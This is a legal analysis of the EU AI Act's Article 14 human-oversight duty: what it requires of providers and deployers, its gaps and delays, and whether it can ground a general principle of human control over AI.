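# The EU AI Act's human oversight duty as a precedent for a general requirement of human control

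## The AI Act, its human oversight rule and the question of precedent

The Artificial Intelligence Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, proposed it in 2021. The European Parliament and the Council, where ministers of the member states sit, amended the proposal, and the law entered into force on 1 August 2024. Because it is a regulation and not a directive, it binds companies and public bodies directly, without national laws to implement it. The Commission calls it the first comprehensive legal framework on AI in the world in its overview of the law, *AI Act*.

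Article 14 requires companies that build AI for certain sensitive purposes, such as hiring or lending, to build it so that people can effectively oversee it while it runs. It can be read narrowly as a product rule, like a rule that lawnmowers need an off switch, or widely as an early piece of a general requirement that humans stay in control of AI, and so as a precedent that lawmakers and courts can point to. The choice between these readings depends partly on what Article 14 demands and of whom, and on what people mean by "precedent" and "control", since both words are used in several senses.

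### How the Act is built

The AI Act grades AI systems by the risk they pose and general-purpose AI models by their capabilities, as the European Parliament's research service explains in *AI Act* (2025).

The Act sorts AI systems into four grades of risk. The highest covers nine prohibited practices, including social scoring, untargeted scraping of the internet to build facial recognition databases, and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. The newest prohibition, on AI that generates child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent, took effect on 2 December 2026. The second grade covers high-risk systems, which are lawful but must meet a long list of requirements. Systems in the third grade carry only transparency duties. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) gives the main examples: users must be told that they are dealing with an AI system, and providers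 of image, audio, video and text generators must mark the output as synthetic in a machine-readable way. The Act leaves the remaining systems, which pose minimal or no risk, unregulated.

An AI system can be classed as high-risk in two ways. The first is under Annex I, a list of EU product safety laws. An AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by one of those laws, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an outside safety assessment. The Commission's example is AI in robot-assisted surgery. The second is under Annex III, a list of uses that includes scoring exams, sorting CVs, rating loan applicants' credit and identifying people remotely by their faces. Under certain conditions, a provider can treat an Annex III system as not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, but must document that assessment before selling the system.

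Neither route to high-risk status depends on a system's technical sophistication, so a simple program that scores loan applicants can be high-risk while a far more capable chatbot that drafts holiday itineraries is not.

The Act places its duties mainly on providers and deployers. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a "provider" as a body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A "deployer" uses an AI system under its own authority, unless the use is personal and non-professional. If a software firm writes a CV-sorting program and sells it to a bank, the firm is the provider and the bank is the deployer. If the bank had written the program for its own use, it would be both. The bank tells an employee in its personnel department to watch over the program. This report calls that employee the overseer,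 because the Act has no single term for the role and refers to the "natural persons" (human beings, as opposed to companies) who have the task of oversight.

The distinction between a system and a model also matters throughout. The Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some degree of autonomy and infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. A model is a component of such a system. Under *Recital 97 Precise definition of individual AI systems*, on ai-act-law.eu, a model becomes a system only when someone adds further parts, such as a user interface. Recitals are the numbered explanatory paragraphs that come before the articles of an EU law.

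A general-purpose AI model, such as OpenAI's GPT models or Google's Gemini models, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and developers can build it into many different products. If the same model is used in a customer service chatbot and a CV-sorting program, Article 14 applies to the CV-sorting program, which is a high-risk system, but not to the chatbot or the model itself. The Act covers models in a separate chapter, with extra duties for those whose capabilities match the most advanced and which therefore carry what it calls systemic risk. AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with some independence, have no category of their own. The European Commission considers that an agent will typically contain a general-purpose model and will itself count as a system, because it usually has some form of interface. Article 14 therefore applies to agents intended for a high-risk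 use, but not to others.

### Article 14 and its starting dates

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design and develop high-risk AI systems so that natural persons can effectively oversee them while the systems are in use. The article is one of a set of requirements for high-risk systems that also covers risk management, the quality of training data, technical documentation and cybersecurity.

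Nobody has to comply with Article 14 yet. It was due to apply to the uses in Annex III from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force six days before that date and postponed the start to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in Annex I products.

The legislators justified the delay by noting that member states had been slow to set up the authorities that would supervise the rules and that the technical standards were missing. Those standards matter because the Act presumes that a system built to an official European standard complies with the corresponding requirement. According to the European Parliament, the two standards bodies responsible missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first finished standard, on providers' quality management, came out in October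 2026. The others were still in development that month, so providers had no official standard to follow when designing for "effective" oversight.

The rules also exempt a high-risk system that is already on the market when they begin to apply, until its design changes significantly, and its provider may go on selling further units of the same type. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must nevertheless comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed. A private lender that bought its scoring program in 2027 could lawfully run it for many years without Article 14 applying to it.

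By contrast, providers of the most advanced models have had to comply with the rules for those models since 2 August 2025. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, according to its publication *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

The Omnibus left the wording of Article 14 unchanged, but it gave the Commission a power that could narrow the article's reach. If a product safety law on the main Annex I list already protects people at least as well as one of the Act's requirements, the Commission can limit that requirement for the products concerned, provided that overall protection does not fall. The power covers Articles 9 to 15, including the human oversight requirement in Article 14. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify the systems and requirements affected.

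Article 14 is an odd candidate for a precedent, because no authority has enforced it and no court has interpreted it. Smith (2026), in *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts*, identified two cases as the first in any EU court to invoke the Act's substantive provisions directly. Both concern Article 86, which gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on AI, and in his judgement neither can succeed on that basis for now. Claims about what Article 14 achieves are therefore forecasts based on its text or on experience with human overseers in other settings.

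### What "precedent" can mean for a statute

Lawyers usually use "precedent" to mean a court ruling that later courts follow, and Article 14 has produced no such ruling. A statute can still serve as a precedent in a looser sense, in three ways that each require different conditions to work.

Lawmakers can use a statute as a model for other laws, and the Omnibus does this with the AI Act in two areas. In civil aviation, it amends seven articles of the EU's aviation safety regulation so that the Commission must take the AI Act's high-risk requirements "into account" when it writes detailed rules about AI safety components. The instruction for machinery is firmer. The Omnibus takes AI in machinery out of the direct reach of the Act's high-risk requirements and requires the Commission, by 2 August 2028, to write new requirements into machinery law that reflect those of the Act, at a consistent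 level of protection. Human oversight is among the requirements in both cases. In each, the EU legislature chose to extend the rule and decided how much of it to carry over. A parliament outside the EU could also copy all or part of Article 14, or adopt a much broader version, but the Act would not oblige it to.

A statute can also be evidence of an underlying principle, on the view that legislators wrote the rule to give effect to something more general, which holds even where the rule does not apply. A pending case illustrates this reasoning. In a dispute between two Bulgarian insurers, a court in Sofia was considering a report that an expert had prepared with the help of software. The expert had adapted the software to European standards and checked its calculations against his own professional knowledge. The court sent ten questions to the Court of Justice of the European Union, which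 has final authority on the meaning of EU law. In one of them, as translated in EU Law Radar's *Case C-245/25, DZI*, the Sofia court asks whether Article 86 and "the principle of human oversight/verification" allow a court to use such a report only if the expert has verified the result by hand.

The Sofia court did not cite Article 14, and in its question it assumed the principle without showing where it comes from. EU Law Radar points out that, read literally, Annex III covers AI that assists judges but not AI that assists a court's expert, so the high-risk rules probably do not apply to this software. A principle could fill that gap, which explains why a court would want one. But it would also bind people whom the legislature never chose to bind, so it needs much stronger proof than a model does. The court also asked whether it may seek an interpretation of provisions that do not apply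 yet, so the case might end without any answer on oversight.

Finally, a judge can use the AI Act to interpret another law that already applies but is unclear, without claiming a new principle. The Sofia court tried this as well, in a case between a mobile phone operator and a customer about automatically generated invoices. According to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-806/24, YETTEL BULGARIA* (2025), the court asked whether two consumer protection directives, from 1993 and 2011, cover automated decisions of the kind the AI Act describes. It also asked whether the duty to write contract terms in plain language extends to AI-generated invoices, and whether Article 86, read together with consumer law and the right to a fair hearing, means that a human judge can review an automated decision.

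Arguments of this type are modest, but the Court of Justice will consider them only if the reference is admissible. In December 2025 it rejected a later reference between the same parties as manifestly inadmissible. According to the Court's summary in *Case C-502/25, YETTEL BULGARIA II* (2026), the Sofia court had not given enough information about why it needed an answer and how the EU provisions related to national law.

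### Three senses of human control

Like "precedent", the term "human control" is imprecise. A requirement of human control could apply to a single program in an office, to how developers handle the technology, or to the role of AI in society.

**Oversight in use** means that people can monitor, override and stop a particular system while it operates. If the bank's overseer notices that the CV-sorting program has ranked every applicant with a career break at the bottom, she can set the ranking aside and halt the program until someone has investigated. Article 14 describes both the power to disregard an output and the power to interrupt the system with a "stop" button or something similar.

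**Control over the system** means that people can reliably direct, change or shut down an AI, whatever anyone uses it for. Suppose a software company runs an agent that writes code and installs it on the company's own servers. Its engineers have control in this sense if the agent stops when they order it to and they can retrain it when it behaves badly. Writing code is not one of the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, so the engineers could lose control of the agent completely without any high-risk use being involved.

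**Collective human control** means that humanity keeps final authority over how far AI takes over human roles and decisions. A country could lack it even if every bank, ministry and court appointed an attentive overseer for each AI system it bought. After twenty years, software might decide nearly all loan applications, benefit claims and minor criminal cases, although parliament had never voted to hand such judgments to machines. This could happen even if an overseer could have stopped any one of the systems at any time. The country would have collective control if its parliament could vote to keep these judgments in human hands and enforce that decision.

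Control in one of these three senses can exist without control in another. The bank's overseer can ignore the program's ranking even though the bank cannot alter the underlying model, which belongs to another company. The agent's engineers may be able to shut it down at will while no one is watching what it does. Because the word "control" covers all three senses, an argument can start with a stop button and end with the future of humanity without making the change of subject clear. Any argument from Article 14 to a general requirement must therefore be tested separately for each sense. Someone could consistently hold that the article is a good model for laws on oversight in use but no evidence of a principle about collective human control.

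## What Article 14 demands of those who build and use high-risk systems

Nearly everything in Article 14, titled "Human oversight", concerns how a product is designed before anyone uses it. For example, a software firm that sells a CV-sorting program to a bank must make oversight possible. The bank's own duties come mostly from other articles, which are less clear than one would expect.

### Designing for oversight

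The first paragraph requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can "effectively" oversee them. This includes suitable interface tools, meaning the screens, alerts and controls a person uses to follow and steer the system. A company that sees itself as only a user can end up owing this duty. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026) lists several ways this happens, including when a company puts its own brand on another firm's high-risk system or creates an agent for a high-risk purpose such as sifting CVs.

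The Act does not define "effectively" or specify what share of errors an overseer must catch or how quickly she must be able to react. The closest it comes to a standard is Article 8, under which providers must meet the requirements in light of the system's intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art (amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Providers should therefore have to do more as interface tools improve.

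The purpose of oversight under paragraph 2 is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. These include risks from the intended use and from reasonably foreseeable misuse, for instance if the bank uses a program built to rank applicants for clerical jobs to rank applicants for branch manager. Oversight matters "in particular" for risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, which makes the overseer a backstop. Article 9, on risk management, likewise requires the provider to design risks out as far as technically feasible, add controls for those it cannot remove, and inform and, where appropriate, train the deployer. A provider that knows its program marks applicants down for career breaks should therefore fix the program rather than rely on the bank's overseer to correct the result for each applicant.

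Paragraph 2 makes it hard to read a general requirement of human control into Article 14. It treats oversight as a way to reduce risk, so it supports oversight only where it has that effect, and gives no reason to keep a person in charge of a system that she makes more dangerous.

Paragraph 3 requires oversight measures to be "commensurate" with the system's risks, autonomy and context of use, so a program that rejects applicants on its own needs more oversight than one that only proposes a shortlist. The provider can build the measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. In the CV program, the provider might build in a hold on all rejection emails until the overseer releases them. The bank might have a second recruiter reread fifty rejected applications each week.

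The words "when technically feasible" apply only to the built-in measures, so a provider that cannot build a control can hand the task to the deployer. Read literally, the paragraph lets a provider that could build one do the same, because it allows "either one or both" types of measure. That would let a firm replace an expensive control with instructions in the manual. Article 9's preference for design counts against this reading. So does the draft European standard on human oversight, which the German standards institute DIN released as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). It has separate clauses on when measures may be left to the deployer and on limits to the remaining risk.

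### Five abilities and one CV-sorting program

Under paragraph 4, the provider must supply the system in a way that lets the person overseeing it, "as appropriate and proportionate", do five things, listed as (a) to (e). Suppose the bank has received 3,000 applications for 40 trainee posts. The program gives each applicant a score from 0 to 100, proposes the top 200 for interview and drafts rejection emails to the rest.

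Under (a), the overseer must be able to understand what the program can and cannot do, and to monitor it well enough to notice and deal with malfunctions. If the firm trained the program mostly on applications from recent graduates, she needs to know that its scores mean little for a 45-year-old nurse who wants to change careers. A manual can cover that, but the program has to show her running figures for her to notice that the share of women in the top 200 has halved since the last intake.

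Under (b), she must be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output. This is the weakest requirement on the list, because the provider only has to keep her aware of the tendency and might argue that a warning on the login screen is enough. AESIA (2025), Spain's supervisory agency for AI, goes further in its guide to Article 14. It recommends a "forced error" mode, which tests users' judgement and how far they trust the system. In the bank, the program could occasionally place a made-up and plainly unsuitable applicant near the top and record whether she objects. DIN's draft also separates awareness of automation bias from testing for it. Whether warnings or tests make people more critical is a question for experiments.

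Under (c), she must be able to interpret the output correctly. A score of 71 could mean a 71% chance of doing well in the job, a better result than 71% of the other applicants, or a sum of points. If she guesses wrong, she will misuse the program even if it works as the firm intended. The aids AESIA suggests include counterfactual explanations, which show what would have had to be different for the result to change. For example, the program might show that the applicant would have scored 80 with one more year in customer service.

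Under (d), she must be able to decide "in any particular situation" not to use the program, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. She might take an applicant with an unusual career out of the ranking and read his file herself, invite someone the program ranked 600th, or withdraw a rejection.

The Polish lawyer Krzysztof Wojdyło argues in *Human oversight of AI systems* (In Principle) that the options in (d) are alternatives, so where an output is irreversible, it is enough that the overseer can decide not to use the system in that particular case. If the overseer always had to be able to reverse the output, the Act would ban every high-risk system whose outputs nobody can undo, including some in critical infrastructure and medicine. The "or" in the text fits his reading. This reading is still demanding, because the overseer can make that choice in time only by seeing the case before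 the output takes effect.

Under (e), she must be able to intervene in the program's operation, or interrupt it so that it halts "in a safe state". This is simple for the bank, because when the program stops, no emails go out and the applications wait. It is harder for an insulin pump, one of AESIA's two running examples. Cutting the pump's power could harm the patient, so the provider has to work out what the pump should do after someone presses stop.

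None of the five abilities lets the overseer repair the program. She can end the bank's use of it, but the firm's other customers can keep using it. Paragraph 4 thus covers only oversight of a system's use, which it describes in some detail. A law requiring control over the system itself would have to include other abilities, such as correcting a faulty model or withdrawing it everywhere at once.

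The phrase "as appropriate and proportionate" applies to the whole list, including the stop button. Wojdyło's In Principle article takes "proportionate" to concern intensity, so that people might check a low-risk system at intervals but watch a highly autonomous one constantly. It takes "appropriate" to concern fit, so if a system's effects are easy to undo, for example, the overseer may not need the option of not using it in a particular case. Wojdyło warns against using the phrase to drop measures altogether, and would rather providers redesign their systems or accept slower ones than weaken the requirement to suit the product. This is one lawyer's view of the limit, and the text sets no minimum that clearly applies regardless of proportionality. Because of this flexibility, Article 14 is easy to copy into laws on very different products but hard to restate as a firm rule.

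### Two people to confirm a match

Only paragraph 5 of Article 14 forbids acting on a system's output until people have checked it. It covers remote biometric identification, in which an AI system identifies people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing their faces or other biometric data with a database. For example, if a stadium's cameras match a visitor's face with a list of banned fans, the stadium may not turn him away based on the match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. This arrangement, in which no decision takes effect without a human contribution, is called human in the loop.

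The planned European standard is meant to enforce this by technical means. DIN's draft has clauses on preventing the release of unreviewed identifications, keeping reviewers independent of one another, and reviewers' competence. Independence matters because a second reviewer who can see the first one's verdict adds little.

The two-person check does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A stadium owner therefore always needs two people to confirm a match, but the police may be exempt. The police still face limits under the European Commission's *Article 26* when they use systems that identify people from recordings after the event. They may not take a decision with adverse legal effects on a person based solely on such a system's output. They also need authorisation from a court or a similar authority, within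 48 hours at the latest, unless they are making the first identification of a suspect from objective facts directly linked to the offence.

The strictest form of human control in Article 14 covers only one technology, and legislators may waive it for police and border guards, whose mistakes can deprive a person of liberty. An argument for a wider rule based on Article 14 therefore has to rest mainly on the article's earlier, less strict paragraphs.

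### Must anyone actually oversee?

The overseer at the bank now has a screen, a manual and a stop button, but it is hard to find a provision in the Act that requires anyone to look at the screen.

Deployers must take appropriate measures to use the system according to the provider's instructions (Article 26(1)), which must describe the oversight measures (Article 13(3)(d)). They must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support (Article 26(2)). They remain free to organise their own resources and activities when they put the provider's oversight measures into practice (Article 26(3)).

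Wojdyło's In Principle article first argues that these provisions create no duty to oversee. Providers must make systems that people can oversee, but the Act does not expressly require systems that cannot run unsupervised. Deployers must follow the provider's instructions, but a careless provider might leave oversight out of them. The duty to assign oversight to qualified people, read literally, covers only who should oversee the system if anyone does. The deployer's freedom to organise its activities also supports this reading. For biometric identification, where the legislators wanted a human check before every decision, they explicitly required one. They could have bound all deployers by adding one sentence obliging them to ensure that natural persons effectively oversee the system during its deployment. Wojdyło calls this omission an essential defect of the Act.

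He nevertheless rejects the conclusion, based on context and purpose. Recital 66 says the requirements for high-risk systems, including human oversight, are necessary to mitigate risks effectively, and recital 73 describes people overseeing how these systems function. A legislator who considered oversight necessary would hardly have made it optional for deployers. One can also derive the duty by reading the articles together. The instructions must contain the oversight measures, so a deployer who has to follow the instructions has to apply the measures, and the freedom in paragraph 3 covers only how the deployer applies them. Finally, Article 27 requires certain deployers to describe how they implement oversight, which makes sense only if they already have to implement it.

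His reply is the better argument, and he could have taken it further. "Deployers shall assign human oversight" is an order, so a bank that assigns nobody breaches it. Article 26(5) also requires deployers to monitor the system's operation on the basis of the instructions. If they have reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and inform the provider or distributor and the authority. Officials seem to take the duty for granted. AESIA reads Article 14(3) to mean that the provider supplies the measures and the deployer must implement them, and the European Commission includes competent human oversight in its non-binding summary of what deployers must ensure.

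However, the provisions do not specify how much oversight is required. The bank could appoint a well-trained overseer with full authority and have her open the program once a month. If the firm's instructions asked for nothing more, a regulator would struggle to identify a provision the bank had broken. The bank can also meet the duty to monitor more easily than most deployers, because financial institutions subject to EU rules on internal governance count as fulfilling it if they comply with those rules.

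A later lawmaker or judge could cite the Act as good authority that high-risk systems must be capable of being overseen. A duty to actually oversee them follows only from reading several provisions together, and how closely they must be overseen depends on each provider's instructions.

### The fundamental rights impact assessment

*Article 27*, as published by the European Commission, comes closest to making deployers document their oversight. Before they first use a system, certain deployers must assess its impact on fundamental rights and send the results to the supervising authority. Among other things, the assessment describes the people the system is likely to affect, the specific risks of harm to them, and how the deployer will carry out the oversight measures given in the system's instructions.

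Few private companies have to do this. The duty covers public bodies and private providers of public services that use Annex III systems, other than those for critical infrastructure. It also covers anyone who uses AI to assess people's creditworthiness or to price their life and health insurance. The bank in the example would have to assess the program that scores its loan applicants. It would have to assess the program that sorts its job applicants only if it counted as a provider of public services. Both programs are still high-risk and need an overseer.

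*Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, a European Commission notice of 16 November 2026, presents a draft questionnaire for these assessments. The Commission's AI Office drew up the questions with input from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, following the structure of Article 27, and added an explanatory note on who must carry out an assessment and when. Anyone can comment until 15 January 2027, and the Commission is looking for deployers to try the questionnaire on their own systems. Once it is final, deployers will have to use it. The duty to carry out an assessment starts in December 2027, when Article 14 also begins to apply to Annex III uses.

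A standard form could let an authority check whether deployers meet the vague duty to oversee, because a deployer with no oversight would have to leave a box empty or write something untrue. But Article 27 requires deployers to describe oversight "according to the instructions for use", so the description also depends on what the provider wrote and will lack detail if the instructions do.

National parliaments may be able to require more than the Act does. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU’s AI Act*, a journal article on the obligations of deployers, treats Article 27 as a minimum that member states may exceed, and contrasts it with the duties of providers, which the Act harmonises fully so that AI products can move freely between countries. If that is right, a member state could demand closer scrutiny from public bodies that use AI but could not add its own design requirements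 to Article 14. Article 2(11) also expressly allows member states to keep or pass laws that protect workers better when employers use AI. A country could use this to require that a person decide on every dismissal.

### What falls outside the duty

The largest and most deliberate gap in Article 14 is that it leaves out every system that is not high-risk. The legislators considered where to require oversight and drew up lists, so anyone who claims that the article already expresses a requirement for all AI has to explain why the lists were needed.

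The high-risk category may be expanding, however. In May 2026 the Commission published draft guidelines on which systems belong in it. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, the draft treats a general-purpose product as high-risk if its documentation does not consistently limit or exclude high-risk uses. The firm considers this a very significant expansion that could bring chatbots and agents under the high-risk requirements. This would be an odd way to make the requirements more general, since a provider could avoid them by rewriting its terms of use and manuals.

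Some high-risk systems also fall outside Article 14. Where AI is part of a product such as a car, an aircraft or a train, the Act mostly leaves the requirements to the laws specific to those products. This gap is weak evidence of the legislators' view of human control, because they chose to regulate these products in a different way and did not decide against oversight.

Article 6(3) contains the exemption for Annex III systems that pose no significant risk, for instance because they do not materially influence a decision. A system qualifies if its provider intends it for one of four kinds of task:

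- a narrow procedural task;
- improving the result of work that a person has already completed;
- detecting patterns in earlier decisions, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
- preparing for an assessment that falls under Annex III.

A program that only converts uploaded CVs into a uniform layout might qualify for the exemption from high-risk status. Because the Act always treats an Annex III system that profiles individuals as high-risk, the bank's program, which profiles people by scoring them, cannot qualify.

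A firm also cannot argue that its CV program needs no oversight features because a recruiter always makes the final decision. In draft guidelines quoted by Data Protection Report, the Commission takes the view that human involvement "has no effect on the classification". Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) warns that the exemption could be narrower than many providers expect.

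Article 6(3) is the gap that least weakens the claim that the oversight duty is general. It removes the duty mainly where a system has little influence on people's decisions, which fits the idea that oversight should apply wherever a machine does have such influence. But that idea concerns only oversight in use, so it does not support a requirement about control over the system or about how much a society hands over to AI.

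The Act does not apply to systems developed or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so a face recognition system that an army shares with the ordinary police stays within it. The exclusion mostly reflects the limits of the EU's powers, since the same paragraph protects the member states' competence over national security. It is therefore weak evidence that the legislators thought human control unnecessary for the excluded systems. Still, a general principle cannot take Article 14 as its model for those systems, which include autonomous weapons, the case in which most people would want a human in control.

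The Act excludes AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. It also excludes all research, testing and development before a product reaches the market, apart from tests in real-world conditions. A provider will still have to consider oversight during development, because the interface has to be built before the system is sold, but nobody has to oversee the system in the laboratory. This matters little for oversight in use, but it leaves a serious gap in control over the system, because a developer can lose control of a powerful AI during training or testing, long before there is a deployer to appoint an overseer.

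Private individuals have no duty to oversee the systems they use. A man who runs a credit-scoring program at home before lending money to his cousin does not have to assign anyone to oversee it, though the provider must still build in the means of oversight, such as a stop button. This exemption seems reasonable for one person and one loan. It is harder to justify when the concern is collective human control, since millions of people could come to leave their private decisions to AI without anyone breaching the Act.

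The Act generally exempts systems released under free and open-source licences, but not high-risk ones, whose providers must still comply with Article 14.

### Standards, guidelines and fines

A provider that wants to know what "effective" oversight looks like in practice will look first to the European standard, with its presumption of compliance, but that standard is still a draft. When AESIA revised its guide in December 2025, a single draft, prEN 18229-1, was due to cover logging, transparency and human oversight. The standards bodies have since split it. CEN and CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the new version of prEN 18229-1, covers only logging. Oversight now has its own draft, prEN 18229-3, which DIN published on 7 August 2026 and opened to comments in Germany until 7 October.

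The draft sorts oversight measures into retrospective review, intervention after an alert, and continuous monitoring. It also covers how quickly an overseer must react, overloaded overseers, and systems too fast for a person to intervene in real time. Its drafters evidently do not expect someone to approve every output. If the final version keeps these provisions, a provider will be able to claim compliance for some systems that a person reviews only afterwards.

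To speed up work on their AI standards, CEN and CENELEC (2025) announced an exceptional measure that lets a draft skip the formal vote if it does well in the public enquiry. They will then address the comments in the next version. If they use this measure for the oversight draft, a flaw that a trade union or hospital spots during the enquiry may not be corrected until the second edition, after providers have built products to the first.

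Spain's guide is the most detailed official advice on Article 14 so far. It grew out of a Spanish trial scheme in which companies and the authorities tested the Act's requirements together. AESIA presents it as a non-binding introduction and planned to update it after the Omnibus. The agency goes further than the Act in that it considers that a human must be present at some point in any process that involves the AI system. It concedes that people often cannot intervene in every decision, and that intervening in every one would not always be desirable. It also advises companies to test staff after their training and to involve lawyers, auditors and managers, as well as technicians, in overseeing a system.

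The Commission has published little on what Article 14 requires. Its draft guidelines of May 2026 cover which systems are high-risk, and according to EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026), it planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year. The general part, the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), acknowledges that the guidelines are not binding. It also promises separate guidelines on the requirements for high-risk systems and on the duties of providers and deployers. Those guidelines will matter far more for Article 14. The Commission had intended to develop them during 2026, as European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* records, but had not published them by May.

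A deployer that breaches Article 26 risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, according to Standard Intelligence's *Deployer handbook*. The same maximum applies to a provider whose system does not meet Article 14. National authorities can also order a dangerous system off the market if it does not comply with the Act. As In Principle points out, the wording of that power covers any AI system, not only high-risk ones.

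These are large sums for such a loosely defined duty. An authority will have little trouble proving a breach if a CV-ranking program has no way to stop it or set its ranking aside. A breach will be much harder to prove if the controls exist, the overseer has a training certificate, and the only complaint is that she hasn't disagreed with the program's rankings in two years.

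## Whether the duty concerns single decisions or the running system

An overseer who has not disagreed with a program in two years seems to be neglecting her job if she has to check every ranking. But if her job is to watch the program and step in when it goes wrong, she may have had no reason to step in.

The main objection to using Article 14 as a precedent depends on the same ambiguity. The objection is that the legislators designed the article for individual decisions, in which a program produces a score, a match or a diagnosis for one person and somebody else must be able to set it aside. Such a rule would protect applicants and patients one at a time, but it would have almost nothing to do with human control of AI in general.

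### Wording about single outputs

Part of the text supports the objection that the duty concerns single decisions. In the European Commission's consolidated version of Article 14, paragraph 4(d) lets the overseer choose not to use the system "in any particular situation" and disregard, override or reverse its "output". The clauses on automation bias and interpretation also refer to "output". Paragraph 5 requires two people to confirm each identification before anyone acts on it.

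Some writers on compliance assume that the duty concerns single decisions. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) contains a checklist for recruitment software that restates Article 14(1) as the question of whether a human "remains in control of individual decision-making processes". A later item concerns the information the overseer gets in each individual case. But neither "individual" nor "decision" appears in Article 14(1), so the checklist adds the words on which the objection depends.

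Article 86 of the Act explicitly concerns single decisions. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of an Annex III system and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on someone (the text is reproduced in RGPD's *Right to explanation of individual decision-making*). If that person considers the effects harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can demand a clear explanation of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The European consumer organisation BEUC campaigned for this right, and insists in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations must enable consumers to challenge the result, for instance when a lender turns them down. According to an AlgoSoc commentary, Article 86 will probably achieve less, because EU data protection law already contains an equivalent right and the new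 one covers only high-risk systems.

Article 86 gives the objection little support. It grants the affected person a right after the decision, while Article 14 specifies what an overseer must be able to do while the system runs. The scope of Article 86 even counts against the objection, because it excludes the critical infrastructure systems in Annex III, which Article 14 covers. A program that regulates pressure in a gas network makes no decisions about people, but its provider must still make it possible to oversee.

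### Wording about the system

Article 14(1) requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems throughout "the period in which they are in use". Paragraph 4(a) adds the detection of anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance, most of which become visible only across many outputs. Nobody can tell from one refused pensioner whether a lending program is faulty, but someone who sees that it refused every pensioner for a month has reason to suspect a fault. The stop button in paragraph 4(e) halts the program for everyone, including applicants whose results nobody disputes.

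*Recital 73* goes further than the article and covers a system's impacts over its whole lifecycle, which is longer than its period of use. Where appropriate, the oversight measures should also guarantee that the system responds to its human operator and has built-in operational constraints "that cannot be overridden by the system itself". A lender could create such a constraint by storing a cap on loan size in ordinary banking software that the AI model cannot change.

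The recital's language comes closer to control over the system than anything in Article 14, since it addresses the possibility that a system might act against its limits. But it has little legal weight, because courts use recitals to interpret articles and do not treat them as separate duties. Article 14 mentions measures that the provider builds in, but it does not require any that the system cannot override.

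Researchers who define oversight also tend to start from the system. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a paper from a Dagstuhl seminar on the subject, defines human oversight as deliberate human activity that aims to mitigate risks sufficiently "in the use of an AI system for a specific task". Under this definition, the thing to oversee is the use of a system, but only for a specific task, so the definition is much narrower than a general claim about controlling AI.

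As worded, Article 14 covers both single outputs and the running system, so the objection that it covers only outputs is wrong. How the two parts fit together is less clear from the text.

### A gate or a switch

In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) propose sorting kinds of human involvement by asking what causes the system's output. They find the terms "in the loop" and "on the loop" too vague, because people apply "in the loop" both to a worker whose input the system needs and to a manager who could in theory override it.

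A human is in the loop of a decision process if the process cannot produce an effective output without her contribution. A human is on the loop if the process produces outputs by default, but she can prevent, change or override an output or intervene in the process itself. If she goes home ill, the first process stops producing effective outputs, while the second continues.

Small changes in design can move a person from one role to the other. On a well-known scale of automation that Baum and Laux discuss, the computer at level five carries out its suggestion only if the human approves, while at level six it acts unless the human vetoes the suggestion within a limited time. On the scale, this is one more step towards autonomy, but Baum and Laux consider it a change of kind because the computer now acts if the human does nothing. A compulsory sign-off is still a gate even if the employee clicks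 through it without reading.

They distinguish three forms of being on the loop:

- **Synchronous:** she can intervene before the output in question takes effect. An employee who watches a live dashboard does this, and so does one who goes through a day's decisions in the evening before the lender releases them, because the delay itself makes no difference.
- **Asynchronous:** she reviews what the system has already done, for example in a weekly audit, and corrects how it will behave in future.
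- **Anticipatory:** she sets limits before the system acts and revises them in the light of experience. Their example is a car that brakes in an emergency faster than any driver could intervene. A person can still adjust beforehand how sensitive the brakes are.

Only the synchronous form can change the decision at hand. The asynchronous and anticipatory forms work on the process that produces the decisions.

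Baum and Laux treat human oversight as a demanding version of being on the loop. An overseer must be systematically prepared to monitor the system and in a position to intervene to substantially reduce its risks, but she need not take part in every decision. If they are right, the objection mistakes taking part in decisions for overseeing them. A person who has to approve each loan is helping to run the process, and may therefore lose the distance she needs to judge it.

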